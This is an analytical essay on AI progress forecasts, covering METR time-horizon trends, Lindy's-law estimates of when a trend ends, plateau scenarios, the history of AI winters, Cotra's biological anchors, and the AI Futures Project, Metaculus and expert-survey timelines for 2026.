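A constant gap would only delay the trend. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a 20-month delay. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap was widening. This slower growth in real work is the best evidence for flattening in the 2026 record. It covers only a few months, though, and staff may have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down its success rate even if its ability kept rising.

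Other critics object to the graph itself. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that some of the gains probably come from tools around the model rather than larger models. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the tasks unrealistic and the sample of people small and biased. METR agrees about the tasks and has found that AI does worse on messier ones. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of an engineer's job. They are weaker evidence of a plateau, because the tasks were just as artificial when the models were failing them. Gains from tools also count as progress if the question is what AI systems can do, although tools may have a different ceiling from the models.

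### How long an unexplained trend should last

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ge and his colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that forecasters tend to expect the flattening to start just as they are writing. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts had failed. People who expected aircraft to keep getting faster after 1970 made the opposite mistake.

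He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what causes it. For someone who doesn't understand the causes, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He counts the current era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026, and he puts the chance that the trend would end within two more years at 22 percent.

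The figure follows from assuming that people are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. Let T be its total length. The share that has already passed, 7/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within two more years if T is at most 9, which means that 7/T is at least 7/9. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. More generally, for a trend that has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within n more is

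1 − a/(a + n)

which is 50 percent when n = a. So seven more years is the median forecast. The average is infinite, because the formula gives a small chance to extremely long trends.

If "on average" means the ordinary mean, the formula has to change. Alexander used a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting at least n more years is (a/(a + n))^s. His estimate uses s = 1. The mean remaining life is a/(s − 1), which equals a only when s = 2. The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40 percent. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution even means for AI.

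The starting date matters even more. Alexander writes that the clock should run from the last time the trend changed shape. By Epoch AI's analysis that was in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, only about 20 months before his post:

| Assumption | Ends within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend began in 2017 | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| Trend began in 2019 | 22% | 42% | 59% |
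| Trend began in 2019, s = 2 | 40% | 66% | 83% |
| Trend began in September 2024 | 55% | 75% | 86% |

The calculation also counts any change of shape, including another acceleration, so even 55 percent isn't the chance of a plateau alone. And people debate whether a trend is ending when it has become impressive or expensive, rather than at a random moment, and that may be unusually late in the trend.

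Lindy's law is still useful against the claim that a plateau must be imminent simply because exponentials always end. It is less useful as a forecast, because people know some of the causes of AI progress. For example, chips and capital can't keep growing at recent rates for another seven years, so a slowdown by then is more likely than not unless algorithms improve faster.

Alexander later addressed another objection, that AI needs a new paradigm before it can match people. Readers of Astral Codex Ten singled out his point that companies are content with scaling while it works and could all start looking for a new approach if it stopped working. One reader cited the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that a system trained to imitate people can't become a true continual learner, one that keeps learning from experience as humans do. On this view, nobody can predict how long the missing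 step will take. Another reader replied that models already learn in other ways during training, and that companies have little reason to build continual learners while they replace their models every few months.

A large search effort would make a successor to scaling more likely, but it wouldn't guarantee one, as the history of supersonic airliners shows. If companies wait until scaling stalls before they search seriously, progress will pause for as long as the search takes.

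## How the choice of picture changes a forecast

To forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability, people need a starting point and an assumed curve of progress. Those who agree on the starting point can still arrive at dates decades apart, because they assume different curves or care about different levels of ability.

### From a curve to a date

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double seven times to reach it. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total in months is

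4 × (1 − r⁷) / (1 − r)

or simply 28 if r = 1.

| Assumed curve | Months to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time (r = 0.9) | 21 | January 2028 |
| Each doubling takes four months (r = 1) | 28 | August 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 25% more time (r = 1.25) | 60 | April 2031 |
| Ceiling below 2,000 hours | never | – |

These dates are calculated from the curves and are not predictions. After three doublings, the first two curves are only about a month apart, a difference too small to detect with METR's measurements. But on the first curve, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, in August 2029.

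Starting from a newer measurement makes little difference. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. From 40 hours at Astra's release in September, reaching 2,000 hours would take 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

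A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would not necessarily have general intelligence. METR measures horizons mostly on technical tasks that software can grade, and the model would still fail half the tasks of that length. An employee who works about 2,000 hours in a year also chooses what to work on, learns from mistakes and notices when the goal has changed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in August 2026 that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

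That uncertainty affects the forecast dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required for this milestone from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With four-month doublings, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In real research the horizon is much shorter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish such work without human help:

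| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's success curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. Two groups of tasks are too few for a precise fit, but the result would explain why Naam, who looked at the 80% level, found so little growth.

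A horizon of one working week on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long as one of 2.2 hours. If that ratio held, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon on tests would have a horizon of less than three working weeks in OpenAI's research.

### When a plateau matters

A plateau delays an outcome only if it comes before the level that matters. The next table uses logistic curves that start at 16 hours and at first double every four months:

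| Ceiling | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 1,900 hours | never |
| 2,200 hours | 41 |
| 4,000 hours | 32 |
| 20,000 hours | 28 |
| None | 28 |

Lowering the ceiling from 20,000 hours to 4,000 adds only four months to the forecast, but lowering it from 2,200 to 1,900 changes the forecast from three and a half years to never. So even if AI progress does flatten, the delay may be small.

The effect of a plateau depends on whether the technology is already good enough for a given use. Airliners stopped getting faster at about 900 km/h, too slow to cross the Atlantic in two hours but fast enough for mass tourism. AI might likewise level off after it can write most software but before it can run a company. Whether it first reaches the level needed to take over AI research matters especially, because feedback from that research might then raise the whole curve.

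Some thresholds are so high that a trend would hit another limit before reaching them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, starting at about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is most of the world's current output, so revenue could reach it only if AI made the world economy much larger. The group gives the method some weight, but notes that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to general AI.

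### A surge followed by a long tail

People who hold the burst-and-plateau picture can still expect advanced AI soon. Chips, power and money for AI are growing at rates that can't last, so experiments and training will grow faster in the next few years than in later years. A forecaster might therefore give a high yearly chance of developing advanced AI for the next few years and a lower one after that.

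The table below compares three invented forecasts for the same milestone, each starting with a 10 percent chance in 2027. In the first, the yearly chance rises by five percentage points every year. In the second, it stays at 10 percent. In the third, it falls to 2 percent after 2030. Each yearly chance applies only if the milestone hasn't already happened.

| By the end of | Rising chance | Constant chance | Surge, then plateau |
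|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 54% | 34% | 34% |
| 2035 | 97% | 61% | 41% |
| 2040 | over 99% | 77% | 46% |
| 2050 | over 99% | 92% | 56% |
| 2100 | over 99% | over 99% | 84% |

The median years of the three forecasts are 2030, 2033 and 2044. In the third forecast, the four years of the surge have the same total probability as the 37 years that follow, although the median falls well after the surge.

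That median also depends heavily on when the surge ends. If the high yearly chance lasts until 2032, the median moves from 2044 to about the end of 2035. If it lasts only until 2028, the median moves to 2052. Ord's expectation of a slowdown from 2027 could therefore shift a median by decades while hardly changing the chance of success in the next year.

Forecasters who expect rapid acceleration use a milder version of this shape. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers by January 2030, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, if development went as fast as technically possible. Those figures imply a yearly chance of about 24 percent before 2030 and 13 percent from 2030 to 2035. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed part of the long tail to computing power and human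 research labour growing more slowly later on.

### The two AI winters

AI has gone through two periods of reduced funding and interest, called AI winters. Before the first, many researchers expected quick success. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The first setback came in 1966, when an American government committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Research on machine translation then lost most of its funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI methods worked on toy problems but failed on realistic ones, where the number of possibilities exploded. Britain stopped supporting AI research at most of its universities, and the American defence research agency DARPA cut its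 grants too. Historians usually date this AI winter from 1974 to 1980.

Expert systems ended the plateau in AI. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers had collected from specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each computer order needed, and by 1986 it estimated that XCON saved $40 million a year. Japan started a large national programme in 1982, and the United States and Britain responded with their own.

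The second winter began in 1987, when the market for computers specialised for AI collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Companies also found that expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. DARPA cut its spending again, and Japan's programme ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Many accounts end this winter around 1993, but some extend it to about 2000. The field recovered gradually as researchers moved to methods that learn from data, which faster computers and the internet made much more useful. The present boom grew out of a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

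This history fits the burst-and-plateau picture well. Each boom relied on one family of methods, stalled when those methods met problems they couldn't handle, and gave way to something different. The history also counts against treating a winter as the end of progress. Computers kept getting faster throughout, and in 1989, during the second winter, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using a method closely related to those that train today's models.

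AI has had two winters in its 70 years as a field, which suggests a chance of about 3 percent a year that another begins, or 25 percent over ten years. Two cases are too few for a precise rate, and circumstances have changed. Earlier AI research depended on funding from a few government agencies, while today's companies have large revenues. But progress now relies much more on rapidly growing spending, so a loss of funding would slow it more directly.

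Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued in early 2026 about how much damage a third winter would do. One thought a collapse in investment would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google could hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. Another replied that nobody would build new chip factories, so the amount of computing power added each year would stop growing. The second point is serious, because existing data centres could keep running but could not supply the growth that forecasts depend on. But chips would still improve. If the amount of calculation a dollar buys kept growing by 41 percent a year, a dollar would buy about eight times as much after a six-year winter.

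### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to derive an AI date from computing power. She forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how much that requirement falls each year as algorithms improve.
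3. Find the year in which somebody could afford it, given cheaper chips and larger budgets.

Cotra used several comparisons with biology for the first step. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution might have done about 10⁴¹. Other estimates fell between these two, based on the size of the brain or the genome and on how long a system would need to practise each task. She weighted the estimates and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

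Developers passed 10²⁴ operations years ago without producing transformative AI, so a literal reading of the lowest anchor was wrong. The larger error was in the second step, where Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The only study then available, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, had found that it halved every 16 months for image recognition. Epoch later estimated that it halved about every eight months for language models.

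| Halving time | Saving over six years |
|---|---|
| 2–3 years (Cotra's assumption) | 4- to 8-fold |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 23-fold |
| 8 months (Epoch) | 512-fold |

Scott Alexander, discussing his review of the forecast on Astral Codex Ten, said that nearly everything else in the forecast was more or less correct, and that even the published figure of 16 months would have put the date far too late.

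One of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had also influenced Cotra's forecast. He argued that if the algorithm figure had been higher, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable-sounding date. He pointed out that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes and attributed them mostly to further thought rather than to events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over a number for which only one study existed. Neither can prove what she would have done, but her 2022 changes show that her forecast depended on more than one judgment.

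The forecast also had two phases, because Cotra expected spending to rise quickly and then grow no faster than the economy. That pattern may still prove right, even though the date was probably too late. If algorithms improve much faster than she assumed, AI is more likely to reach the threshold before spending slows.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes separate forecasts for three milestones. A leading company that has an Automated Coder would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A leading company that has a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

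In August the group introduced a simple way to date the first milestone. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so u − 1 is the extra output it gives them. If that extra output doubles every d months, then after t months

u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where u₀ is the present value. Kokotajlo's estimates were u₀ = 2 and d = 5, with the milestone at u = 20. The extra output then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. If d is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date is November 2027. If AI had made programmers only 4 percent faster so far, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, it would be April 2030.

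The group's fuller model treats the share of programming tasks that AI can do as a logistic curve. Its forecasters set the ceiling above 100 percent because they think it unrealistic that people would always remain better than AI at some important part of the work. That may be right, but it means the curve always crosses the threshold. Someone who expects a plateau at 95 percent could use almost the same equation, and it would give no date for the crossing.

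Forecast timelines became much shorter in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo put that chance at 23 percent in August, according to a reader's comment to the AI Futures Project.

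They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| What they extrapolated | Assumed growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI's judgment about which research to pursue | Linear, at the recent rate | July to September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Recent trend | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Gain per point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
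| Staff reports of their own productivity | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | Feedback from automated research | February 2027 |

These dates depend on the threshold being close and on progress not leveling off before reaching it. They don't depend on an explosion, since even the linear extrapolation gives 2027. The methods also share much of their evidence, including figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

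The earliest date, February, deserves the least confidence. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The February date comes from the few simulated futures that included that speed-up, and the makers now think the model went wrong somewhere. METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

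Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has changed her views on timing as much as anyone. In 2020, her median forecast for transformative AI was three decades away. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers must be working about ten times as fast for overall progress to double, because experiments still need computing power and discoveries get harder. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

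Others accept the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline.

### How those forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

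By early 2026, events were behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and the forecasters later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Second Thoughts quotes a critic who objected that the score came largely from benchmarks and data-centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that the speed-up of research from AI, which drives the rest of the scenario, was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. One of them replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the scenario.

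After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the same speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. If both estimates are right, the quantity that had lagged most passed the prediction within months. But one of them may be wrong, since researchers infer this speed-up from surveys and trends rather than measuring it directly.

Eli Lifland moved his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November 2025, after corrections to the group's models and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In April 2026 he made it about a year and a half earlier. His median for a Superhuman AI Researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. These changes are reasonable responses to new evidence, but a forecast that moves by several years within months can't be precise to the year.

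### Longer forecasts and the sceptics

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a form of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The median was October 2032 for a general AI system that must also pass a harder conversation test, write programs and assemble a model car with a robot. In 2020, forecasters on the site had put this harder milestone roughly half a century away. Forecasters don't have to say what curve they expect progress to follow, so each median combines predictions from people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau.

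In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two medians imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

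| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Replaces all human AI researchers, if nobody slows development | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Beats top professionals in every desk job, if before 2100 | 2047 |
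| Experts | April–May 2026 | Same | 2050 |

Part of the gap comes from the forecasts using different milestones. A company could replace its AI researchers with AI long before AI was better than excellent lawyers, teachers and managers at everything they do. But two decades is a long time on any of the fast curves, so the median expert probably also expects progress to slow before AI reaches the second milestone. The panel answered before METR's assessment, and the institute has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

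LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, expects a plateau for a different reason. He thinks machines need to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, so that they can predict the results of their actions. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and he expects them to level off below the threshold however much computing power they get. If he is right, the date depends on when someone makes a successor work, which trends in today's models can't predict.

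Some of his specific predictions have failed. In an interview in January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even a "GPT-5000". Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. His broader claim could still be true, since a model that answers questions about tables may still be unable to run a laboratory. But the mistake shows how hard it is to predict a method's limits, even for someone who helped to invent it.
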